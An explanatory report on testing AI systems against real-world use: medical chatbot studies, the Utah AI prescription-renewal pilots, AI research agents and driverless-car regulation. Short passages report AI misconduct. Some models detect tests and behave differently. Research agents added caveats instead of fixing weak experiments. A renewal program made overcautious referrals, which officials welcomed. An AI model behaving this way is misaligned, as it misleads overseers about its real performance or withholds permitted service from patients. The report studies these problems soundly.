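Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could each consult one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant had to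 choose a course of action and name the conditions that led them to it. The study collected 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and in a further experiment they had a language model play the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
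| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right course of action no more often than people without one. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without a model.

Information was lost at several points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model, although they had named one almost every time when given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out, since the models offered 2.2 possibilities on average and only about a third were correct. The models also made errors. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar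 words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

People tend to remember the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5%, but the course of action matters more to a patient, and the models were mediocre at choosing one even when working alone. Better conversation could have recovered at most about 12 percentage points on that measure, and the rest would have required better medical judgement.

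Existing tests did little to predict this. Bean, Payne and colleagues collected 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and found cases where a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients' results in naming conditions also bore no relation to those of real people on the same scenarios. The simulated patients varied too little as well. For 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reports a similar problem in an unrelated experiment, where GPT-4o failed to reproduce people's biases and introduced others. Before testing a prescription program on simulated patients, a developer should therefore check them against real ones.

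The Oxford conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Bean, Payne and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but did not know whether people using them would do better too. A model that asks good questions might recover much of what patients leave out, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors who had read the referral letter and taken the patient's history reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. It also reports tests of models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on this part of the consultation, which checked whether they asked the key questions first and corrected a patient's unsafe plan. Such tests can show that a model asks the key questions, but finding out whether worried people answer fully and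 then follow the advice still requires an experiment with human participants.

A renewal program relies less on the patient's memory, but it still depends on the patient to mention a new side effect or an over-the-counter painkiller.

### A hospital unlike the one in the data

Hospitals were using software to predict which patients would become dangerously ill long before anyone proposed that language models renew prescriptions. Epic, an American company that supplies electronic patient records, offered a model that used the record to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the risk was high. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The model had performed well in Epic's own testing.

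In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an external validation of a sepsis-alert model, which means they tested it on patients from somewhere other than the places that supplied its data. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that in that study the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients.

Few doctors would want a tool with those percentages. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The model would catch 23 of them and miss 47. It would raise 180 alerts, 157 of them for patients without sepsis, so about seven alerts in eight would be false. Staff might reasonably start to ignore all the alerts, including the 23 correct ones.

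A model can lose accuracy in a new hospital if the patients are older or sicker, nurses record temperatures at different times, or doctors define sepsis differently. These differences may not show up in the developer's tests, however many patients they include, if all the patients come from hospitals that work in the same way.

The sepsis model is one of 28 cases that Mondal and Bhardwaj collected from medicine, education, law and software, in which a system looked good by its usual measures and then disappointed. In several of them, a good average hid poor results for a particular group or site. Because the collection includes only cases that went wrong, it can't show how often a good score leads to a bad outcome, but it does show that the problem predates chatbots and extends beyond medicine.

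### Work without a set question

Every test so far gave the system a question. In research and much other professional work, choosing the question and deciding what would count as an answer are part of the job. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI agents can do this part too.

They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect that the data a model receives has drifted from the data it was built for. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits and full web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they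 would any conference submission.

They gave one paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other 1, a strong rejection. The agents had handled the engineering almost entirely alone. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The only technical fault a person had to fix was a bug in the harness. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

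The agents showed poor judgement about what to try and when to give up. They began with ideas much like the original authors', then discarded them after quick tests on small or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected that its agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that none could work, which he called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text and left the weak experiments unchanged.

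A research engineering benchmark would not have revealed any of this, because it gives the agent a measure to improve, and choosing that measure is the hardest decision. METR's staff had seen the same weakness in the evaluations that models designed for them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the work, they had already answered the question in their own way, and they are co-authors of the study. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. It is not clear that anonymous peer review would have been better. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that got in. Stronger models have appeared since,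 so the experiment is better evidence about the kind of work that benchmarks miss than about what the best agents can do now.

### What a better test could repair

People who doubt the need for supervised deployment can reasonably argue that these failures strengthen the case for careful testing at least as much as the case for trials in use. Except for the sepsis model, each system's failure could be found without using it for real work. OpenAI's auditors read test problems, METR's maintainers judged changes that would never enter their projects, the Oxford participants' illnesses were fictional, and no conference received the agents' papers.

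The reply seems right about faulty and leaked questions, which can be fixed without deploying the system. Trying a system on real patients doesn't help find mistakes in an answer key. The remedy is to write new questions and keep them private, and AI agents can now do some of the checking. The second OpenAI audit shows that a replacement benchmark may need as much scrutiny as the one it replaces.

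The reply also applies to much of the problem with tests that are too narrow or leave out users. Developers can ask the people who will judge the work to judge a sample of it in advance, and they can recruit members of the public to try the system. Some difference between the test and the work will remain. A maintainer who approves a change today may discover in a year that it has made the code harder to repair. People paid to act out a headache don't feel the stress of real illness, a limitation that Bean, Payne and colleagues acknowledge in their own scenarios. They recommend starting with scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only when a system succeeds.

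Tests of open-ended work are hard to improve, mainly because the work is slow to grade. An expert needs days to assess one paper, so a developer can learn whether an agent sometimes produces good research long before learning how reliably it does so. Grading is still slow after deployment, but the experts are then assessing work that somebody needed anyway.

Differences in setting are the hardest for better tests to cover, because no general test can include the patients and habits of every hospital that might buy a system. A hospital can close part of the gap by trying the system on its own past records, or on current patients in silent mode, where staff don't see the output. Neither shows what happens when staff begin to act on the output. Doctors may treat patients earlier because of an alert, or stop reading alerts because most are false, and in both cases the system's results depend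 partly on how people react to it. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which weakens even a very realistic test.

The officials in Utah could therefore gather a good deal of evidence before any change to the doctors' review. They could ask for privately written cases, for doctors to grade the program's decisions without knowing who made them, and for a trial in which ordinary people request renewals for invented conditions. They would still not know how patients behave after a year of using the program, when some will have learned which answers get a renewal fastest.

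## How is medical AI tested on real patients?

Some facts about a medical AI system can be learned only when real patients use it. Hospitals can limit the danger by gradually increasing its effect on care. At first nobody acts on its output, and by the last stage it may treat most patients without a doctor.

### Steps from silent mode to independent action

A hospital testing a sepsis model in silent mode would log the model's alerts without showing them to staff, wait to see which patients developed sepsis, and count the hits, misses and false alarms. The hospital would learn whether the model is as accurate with its own patients and record-keeping as it was on the developer's data, but not how nurses respond to the alerts.

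Silent mode suits a sepsis model because the model uses records that staff create anyway. Patients have to answer a prescription program's questions, so it cannot run entirely in the background. The nearest equivalent is to have the patient use the program first, then have a doctor handle the renewal from the beginning without seeing the program's questions or recommendation. This takes a full consultation per case, but it produces two independent decisions to compare.

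The usual next step, which is also cheaper, is for a doctor to approve every decision before it takes effect. The clinic learns how often doctors accept the recommendations, what they change and how long the checking takes. But when a doctor stops a bad prescription renewal, nobody finds out whether it would have hurt the patient. How often doctors agree also depends on what they see. If the program never asked the patient about a new painkiller, its summary will not mention one, and the doctor may approve a dangerous renewal. Doctors may also read less closely after a few hundred sound recommendations.

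When review comes afterwards, a doctor checks each prescription hours or days after it goes out. This lets the clinic see what happens when the system's decisions take effect uncorrected, including whether patients get their medicine sooner. But some errors will reach patients before a doctor checks the prescription. A day's delay in catching an error matters little for a cholesterol drug but could matter a great deal for a blood thinner if the patient has started to bleed. The doctor still sees only the record, so anything the program failed to ask about will go unnoticed unless someone phones the patient.

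Checking a random sample of decisions takes much less work than checking them all and gives a good estimate of how often ordinary errors occur, but it is poor at finding rare ones. If 10 of 10,000 renewals were dangerous, a 5% sample would have about a 60% chance of containing none of them. A clinic can improve its chances of finding them by sampling riskier drugs more heavily, for instance by checking every blood thinner renewal and very few vitamin renewals.

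Finally, the system may act alone on cases it classes as routine and refer the doubtful ones to a doctor. Doctors can easily identify unnecessary referrals because they see every referred case, but they don't see the cases that the system should have referred and didn't. To find those, the clinic has to check a sample of the cases the system kept, or follow patients to see who ends up in hospital. The referral rate alone doesn't show whether the system referred the right cases.

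### What a randomised trial adds

Suppose 2% of the people who renew prescriptions through an AI system go to hospital within three months. This figure alone would not show whether the system was doing harm, because its users may be younger or sicker than other patients, or less likely to have a regular doctor. A randomised trial assigns patients or clinicians to groups by chance, so the groups differ only in whether they have the system and in chance differences, which statistical methods can account for.

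*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind, run with OpenAI at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Randomly chosen clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that used a language model to check their notes during the visit and warn them of possible mistakes. The clinicians made every decision themselves. Independent doctors graded the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

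Those are relative reductions in errors that a doctor could detect from the written notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may make their care look better than it was. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients told the researchers that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that difference. OpenAI supplied the model and helped to write the paper. The study is good evidence that a warning system can help clinicians in busy clinics, but it did not test a system that acts without them.

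The Swedish MASAI trial, whose main results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026, measured an outcome that matters more directly to patients, the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored the risk of cancer, and one radiologist read most mammograms, while two read those with the highest risk. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This met the trial's aim of showing that screening with the software was not appreciably worse, but the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

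Interval cancers are much better evidence than agreement between reader and machine, because they are patient outcomes that do not depend on a radiologist's opinion of the software. They do not show whether fewer women died, however. Radiologists also read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports reducing the number of human readers from two to one but provides little evidence about removing them entirely.

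Trials are slow, and a developer may replace the model before the results appear. Even a large trial can miss a harm that affects one patient in 50,000. Utah's prescription pilot has no randomised comparison group, which limits what the state can learn from it.

### The design of the Utah pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the state's terms and, despite its title, is a signed contract. The last signature is dated 24 October 2025, and the pilot opened to the public in January 2026. The state's licensing division agrees that for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, it will not act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

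A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The program compares this with the records of Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. It also asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, changes in health, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

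The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs in nine classes. Some, such as vitamin E and melatonin, are sold without a prescription. Others need much more care, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat.

Doctronic's main evidence when it applied was its comparison with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and impressed the state's Department of Commerce. Both founders co-authored the study. The system's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Many minor complaints get similar treatment whatever their cause, so comparing treatment plans is a fairly lenient test. A state spokesperson nevertheless told Axios that the system's "prescription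 recommendations" had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026).

The pilot has three phases, and press accounts disagree about two of them. Under the signed agreement, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients overall. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes the rule the same way. Becker's Hospital Review and Axios both reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would mean 2,250 prescriptions across nine classes. Under the agreement, phase one could end after only a handful of patients taking a blood thinner had been included, and 250 patients are too few to reveal rare harms. The agreement contains no threshold for each class, but the Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the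 state may have adopted a stricter rule later.

The two sources also disagree about phase two. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, after the prescription has gone out. Sampling begins only in phase three, when doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

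The rule for moving from one phase to the next is much less exact. The agreement names three measures for phase one but sets no pass mark for any of them: the share of requests that the program approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter from the heads of the state's licensing division and AI office, adds that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, again without a number. A pass mark fixed in advance would have made a disappointing result harder to explain away, though it is reasonable to leave officials room for judgement when nobody has run such a program before. The approval rate is also an odd test of safety, since approving requests carelessly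 would raise it.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state released results from the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed those cases, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate. The reviewers judged 31% of the referrals overcautious.

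At these rates, the program would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests and refer the other 280. The first doctor would accept about 655 of the renewals, and the second would accept about 43 more. Neither doctor would be ready to approve the remaining 22 or so on the information available. These are the cases to worry about, because in the later phases the pharmacy would receive them before any doctor had seen them. About 87 of the 280 referrals would be unnecessary.

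The 97% figure deserves less weight than the 91%. The second doctor reviewed only cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the program's score but never lower it. A fairer procedure would also have the second doctor review some of the renewals that the first had accepted, and count the objections.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare. They may well have judged fairly, but the company gains if the program approves more renewals. The state's AI office has since started an independent review. The physicians also relied on information the program had gathered, so the results are mainly evidence that it drew acceptable conclusions from its own interviews. They are much weaker evidence about whether the interviews missed anything.

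Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of requests. Without that number, readers cannot tell how precise the results are. If doctors had agreed with 91 of 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95%. With 910 of 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. If the number of patients alone decided when that phase ended, fewer than 250 had taken part by then.

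The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, also reports that reviewers agree with the program as often as they agree with each other. This would be an impressive result if two doctors had independently decided the same cases without seeing the program's recommendation, but the slides give neither the method nor the figures.

Even perfect agreement with doctors would not show that patients did well. A doctor and a program can both approve a drug that later makes the patient ill, and both can turn down a request from someone who then runs out of medicine. Finding out how patients did would require checking whether they took their drugs, whether their blood pressure stayed under control and how many went to hospital. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*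 (2026), the state promised to track adherence, access, safety, efficiency and cost. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures until later phases.

The same update reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between the program and a doctor, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". This is mildly reassuring, but the agreement only requires the company to report harm it learns of, and a patient who goes to hospital with a side effect may never think to tell the website that renewed the prescription. Outside testers who tried to misuse the program also found possible weaknesses, though the Office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

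The program may also change during the pilot. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in light of the overcautious referrals. But the AI office wrote in its data sheet that overcaution in a new system is "appropriate and welcome". If Doctronic loosens the program, the 91% figure will no longer describe the version in use. The newly approved renewals will come from cases that the old version treated as doubtful, so doctors may well disagree with more of them. It would be sensible to give the new version its own period of full review.

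### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had heard of the agreement only after the program was available to the public. They also rejected the idea that renewals are routine paperwork, writing that a patient who keeps renewing without a proper assessment may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

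State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It also reminded the board that its role is advisory, and invited it to examine the data and help assess future proposals. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, similarly said in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) that the company was "participating in the process as designed".

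The officials had a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger. But the board's main argument was that every renewal needs clinical judgement. That argument is much stronger for phases two and three, when prescriptions go out before a doctor sees them, if a doctor sees them at all. On that point, the officials promised only to look for consistent safety before moving to those phases. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

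How worrying the later phases are depends partly on how much care goes into ordinary prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) argued in a memorandum of 6 May that the usual standard is lower than critics suppose. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests and gives each limited attention. Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill of a medicine the patient already takes, often for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. Online clinics renew long-term medicines for people whose records they have never seen.

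The Office also conceded the comparison's main weakness, which is that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them, while Doctronic's program has a dispensing record and the patient's typed answers. Dispensing records show which drugs a patient collected, but not whether the patient's kidneys are failing or another doctor has just diagnosed bipolar disorder, which would matter for someone renewing an antidepressant. This kind of information is most useful for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot treats.

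The Office considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record, or a free video appointment for patients without one. It decided that Doctronic should instead recommend these steps and record the reasons when patients decline. A requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot is supposed to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

That is a real drawback, but part of the Office's case for accepting the risk conflicts with its own proposals. The Office argues that full records would add little safety because the permitted list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list evidently did include drugs for which test results matter, because later in the same memorandum the Office proposes that patients on three blood thinners, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, should have current laboratory values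 on file before the program releases a renewal. It also wants a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

Other proposals in the memorandum address criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The Office wanted flecainide taken off the list, and it wanted the program to ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, head symptoms and planned surgery, and to refer anyone who answered yes. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Slides for the licensing board later listed the removal of one drug and clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

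These changes are some of the most useful results so far, and the agreement rates contributed little to them. Pharmacists and doctors recognised flecainide as a poor choice by reading the list. They could have done so before launch, and an earlier review had removed several other drugs. The licensing board's complaint that nobody had consulted it therefore now looks stronger. The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

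### New companies, similar phases

Utah admitted more companies while the Doctronic pilot was still producing its first data. In September 2026, Nolla Health launched a program that goes beyond renewals by issuing first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot for adults with acne that is not severe. The program examines photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers, and can choose only from creams and other treatments applied to the skin that doctors have approved in advance.

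| Form of review | Doctronic: renewals of 192 drugs | Nolla Health: first prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review prescriptions after issue | Next 1,000 patients, every decision | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

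Nolla's program needs approval in advance for fewer patients than Doctronic's, although starting a treatment usually takes more judgement than continuing one. This is defensible because an unsuitable acne cream will rarely do serious harm, whereas a mistake with a blood thinner can kill, and because Nolla's program has far fewer treatments to get right. Nolla's evidence before launch is similar to Doctronic's. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. Unlike Doctronic, Nolla worked with the medical board before starting.

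By 8 October the state had also admitted August AI, whose app will authorise routine renewals, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic-floor exercise plans for women, but neither had started. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists a pilot by Legion Health and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state announced outside evaluators together with the new pilots. Evaluators who do not work for the companies would fix one of the clearest faults in Doctronic's early data, especially if they contact patients as well as read records.

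State permission may not be enough for any of these companies. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She said it remains unclear whether Nolla's program is a medical device that needs review by the federal Food and Drug Administration.

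## How do driverless cars earn permission to drive alone?

Before a company can run a driverless commercial service in California, it has to drive a fixed number of miles on public roads with a person ready to take over, and then the same number with nobody in the driver's seat. Utah set no similar threshold for when doctors stop approving each renewal in advance.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted these rules on 28 April 2026. On 24 June, a United Nations forum adopted two regulations that give less weight to fixed thresholds and more to how a manufacturer manages safety. Serious crashes are rare, so regulators everywhere face the problem that a dangerous car can drive a long way before anyone notices.

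### California's three stages

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the order of the stages toward permission to drive alone. Heavy vehicles, rated at more than 10,000 pounds, need ten times as many test miles as light ones. California previously banned self-driving vehicles of this weight.

| Permit | Who must be in the driver's seat | Miles needed first, light vehicles | Miles needed first, heavy vehicles |
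|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | None | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver |
| Driverless commercial service | Nobody | A further 50,000 without one | A further 500,000 without one |

At each stage, truck makers can drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 required miles in other states if they supply the same reports. California will be the only state that requires a specific number of test miles, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*.

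California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a test driver in the first stage to watch both the road and the system, and to be able to take control immediately. Companies can use only people with good driving records, and must train them in the system's limits and in recovering from dangerous situations. Unlike the doctors who review Doctronic's renewals, a test driver can see what the system has missed, such as a cyclist, but may have only a second to act.

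In the second stage, people still support the car remotely. A remote assistant can advise a car that is stuck or give it a new goal, and a remote driver can steer and brake it. Light driverless vehicles also need staff who answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Members of the public may ride in test cars, but the company can't charge them.

For the third stage, the manufacturer submits a description of its safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the department to approve the application if the paperwork is complete and the department is satisfied from the testing that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The rules set no numerical threshold for that risk. Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, as Inside Global Tech notes.

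Officials may never see most of the evidence behind the safety case. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the manufacturer must describe how its evidence supports the argument but need not submit all the evidence, because it may be highly technical and voluminous. The department can ask for more and consult outside experts. How closely it examines a safety case will therefore depend on what its staff think to ask.

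A permit covers the roads, places, speeds, weather and hours in which the car may drive itself, which engineers call its operational design domain. The company must drive its test miles throughout that domain. To add an area or type of road, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, it must apply again, normally after 25,000 more test miles for a light vehicle or 250,000 for a heavy one.

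The list of changes that require a new application does not include new driving software, so a manufacturer could complete its test miles with one version and carry passengers with another. The department has a reason to tolerate this, because a company that finds a dangerous fault should fix it that week rather than after another 25,000 miles. But because the software can change, the miles are evidence about the company's development process as much as about the software in the car today.

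### Why miles and takeovers are weak evidence

If human drivers in a city have three injury crashes per million miles, a car exactly as safe would have about an 86% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one, and a car twice as dangerous would have about a 74% chance. A clean record over that distance therefore barely distinguishes the two. Sidley cites research estimating that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles or more to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

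The 50,000 miles are still useful for finding common faults. A car that stops dead at every set of roadworks will do so many times over that distance. Even for this purpose, the requirement to test throughout the intended domain matters more than the total mileage, because a car can circle a quiet business park for months and never meet a fire engine.

For years, the best-known public figures on driverless cars in California were counts of disengagements, the times when a test driver took over or the system switched itself off. Companies reported these along with their test miles, which came to more than 9 million in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV. Journalists and investors could divide one number by the other to rank the companies.

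The ranking meant very little. One company might test downtown, tell its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and record 40 disengagements in 10,000 miles. Another might test on wide suburban streets, tell its drivers to wait until the last moment, and record two over the same distance. The second company would look 20 times better, but it may only have had easier roads and less cautious drivers. It could improve its figure further by telling its drivers to wait even longer.

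*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general problem with AI systems in use. Regulators collect data to monitor each company, and others then use it to compare companies. The disengagement reports left out private roads, simulation, testing in other states and cars in commercial service. Federal crash reports have different flaws. Companies differ in how much they know about their own crashes, several reports may describe the same crash, and the raw counts aren't adjusted for how far each fleet drove.

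A disengagement rate can still be informative within one company. If the routes, instructions and drivers stay the same and takeovers fall by half, the software has probably improved, but outsiders rarely know whether those conditions held.

California has now dropped the measure. The California DMV says disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since they mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real failures. During testing, companies instead send monthly reports of:

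- system failures that made a test driver take over, even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed;
- driverless cars that came to a stop and needed manual intervention to move, including whether they blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks;
- hard braking on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour, with the object that the system thought it had seen;
- miles driven in autonomous mode.

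Companies must also pass on crash reports and any notice from a police officer who saw the car break a traffic law. Once a company is in commercial service, its reports on miles and immobilised cars become quarterly, and the deployment rules don't require regular reports of hard braking.

When a car brakes hard, the California DMV requires the company to record what it braked for, and "no recognized object" is one of the permitted answers. The reason matters because a car should brake sharply for a child, but doing so for nothing may cause a rear-end collision. The report of system failures leaves more room for interpretation. It covers malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably, and a company might sincerely conclude that a car that misjudged a gap in traffic was working as designed.

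### How the United Nations regulations differ

The UN forum adopted two texts because countries regulate cars in two ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other countries accept the approval. UN Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries that write their own rules based on a shared text, as the United States and China do. China's representative said her country's regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

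A manufacturer must first submit its safety management system to an audit. This system is the set of procedures it uses to find, assess and correct dangers throughout a vehicle's life. An auditor might take a complaint that a car braked for no reason and check whether it reached an engineer who could have stopped the next software release. Evidence about the company is useful because the company will keep changing the car after approval. The UN rules bar systems that modify themselves in service, so manufacturers have to make those changes themselves.

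The evidence about the car comes from virtual, track and road tests. In simulation, engineers can vary one situation thousands of times, for instance by changing the speed and distance at which another car cuts in. On a track, they can repeat a few of those cases with real brakes and a dummy pedestrian. Road tests show how the car handles situations that nobody planned. The regulations also require manufacturers to show that their test tools are credible. A manufacturer could, for example, run the same emergency stop in the simulator and on the track and compare the stopping distances.

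The safety case combines the results into an argument that the car is safe, and monitoring in service checks whether that argument holds on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

This flexibility suits a technology that can fail in ways nobody has listed. A fixed test with 20 situations would encourage manufacturers to prepare for those 20, much as developers can tune a model to a benchmark. But flexibility also puts a heavy burden on whoever reads the safety case. In response to a question from Switzerland, the United Kingdom's representative said that the requirements on an authority's expertise apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to countries that merely receive it. A poor review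 by one authority could therefore put inadequately checked cars on the roads of many countries.

The definition of a word can also cause a safety case to omit a hazard. At a meeting in May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed that "other road users" should include animals. Some other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting postponed the question until July. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists, so the definition may make little practical difference.

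California's mileage rule is cruder, but anyone can check whether a company has met it, and a company can't meet it just by writing a good document. California now combines parts of both approaches. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress in spring 2026, would have moved the United States towards the UN model. According to Sidley, it would have stopped states from restricting automated vehicles whose manufacturer has developed a safety case.

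### What would a competent and careful driver have done?

The UN standard requires automated driving to be at least as good as that of a competent and careful human driver, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. This is a higher bar than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. It doesn't require perfection, since even a careful driver can't avoid every crash.

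A manufacturer could demonstrate this with a mathematical model of the driver. An earlier UN regulation, number 157 on automated lane keeping, offers such models as guidance. Suppose the model driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can on a dry road. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 10.4 metres before braking starts and another 12.7 metres before it stops, about 23 metres in all.

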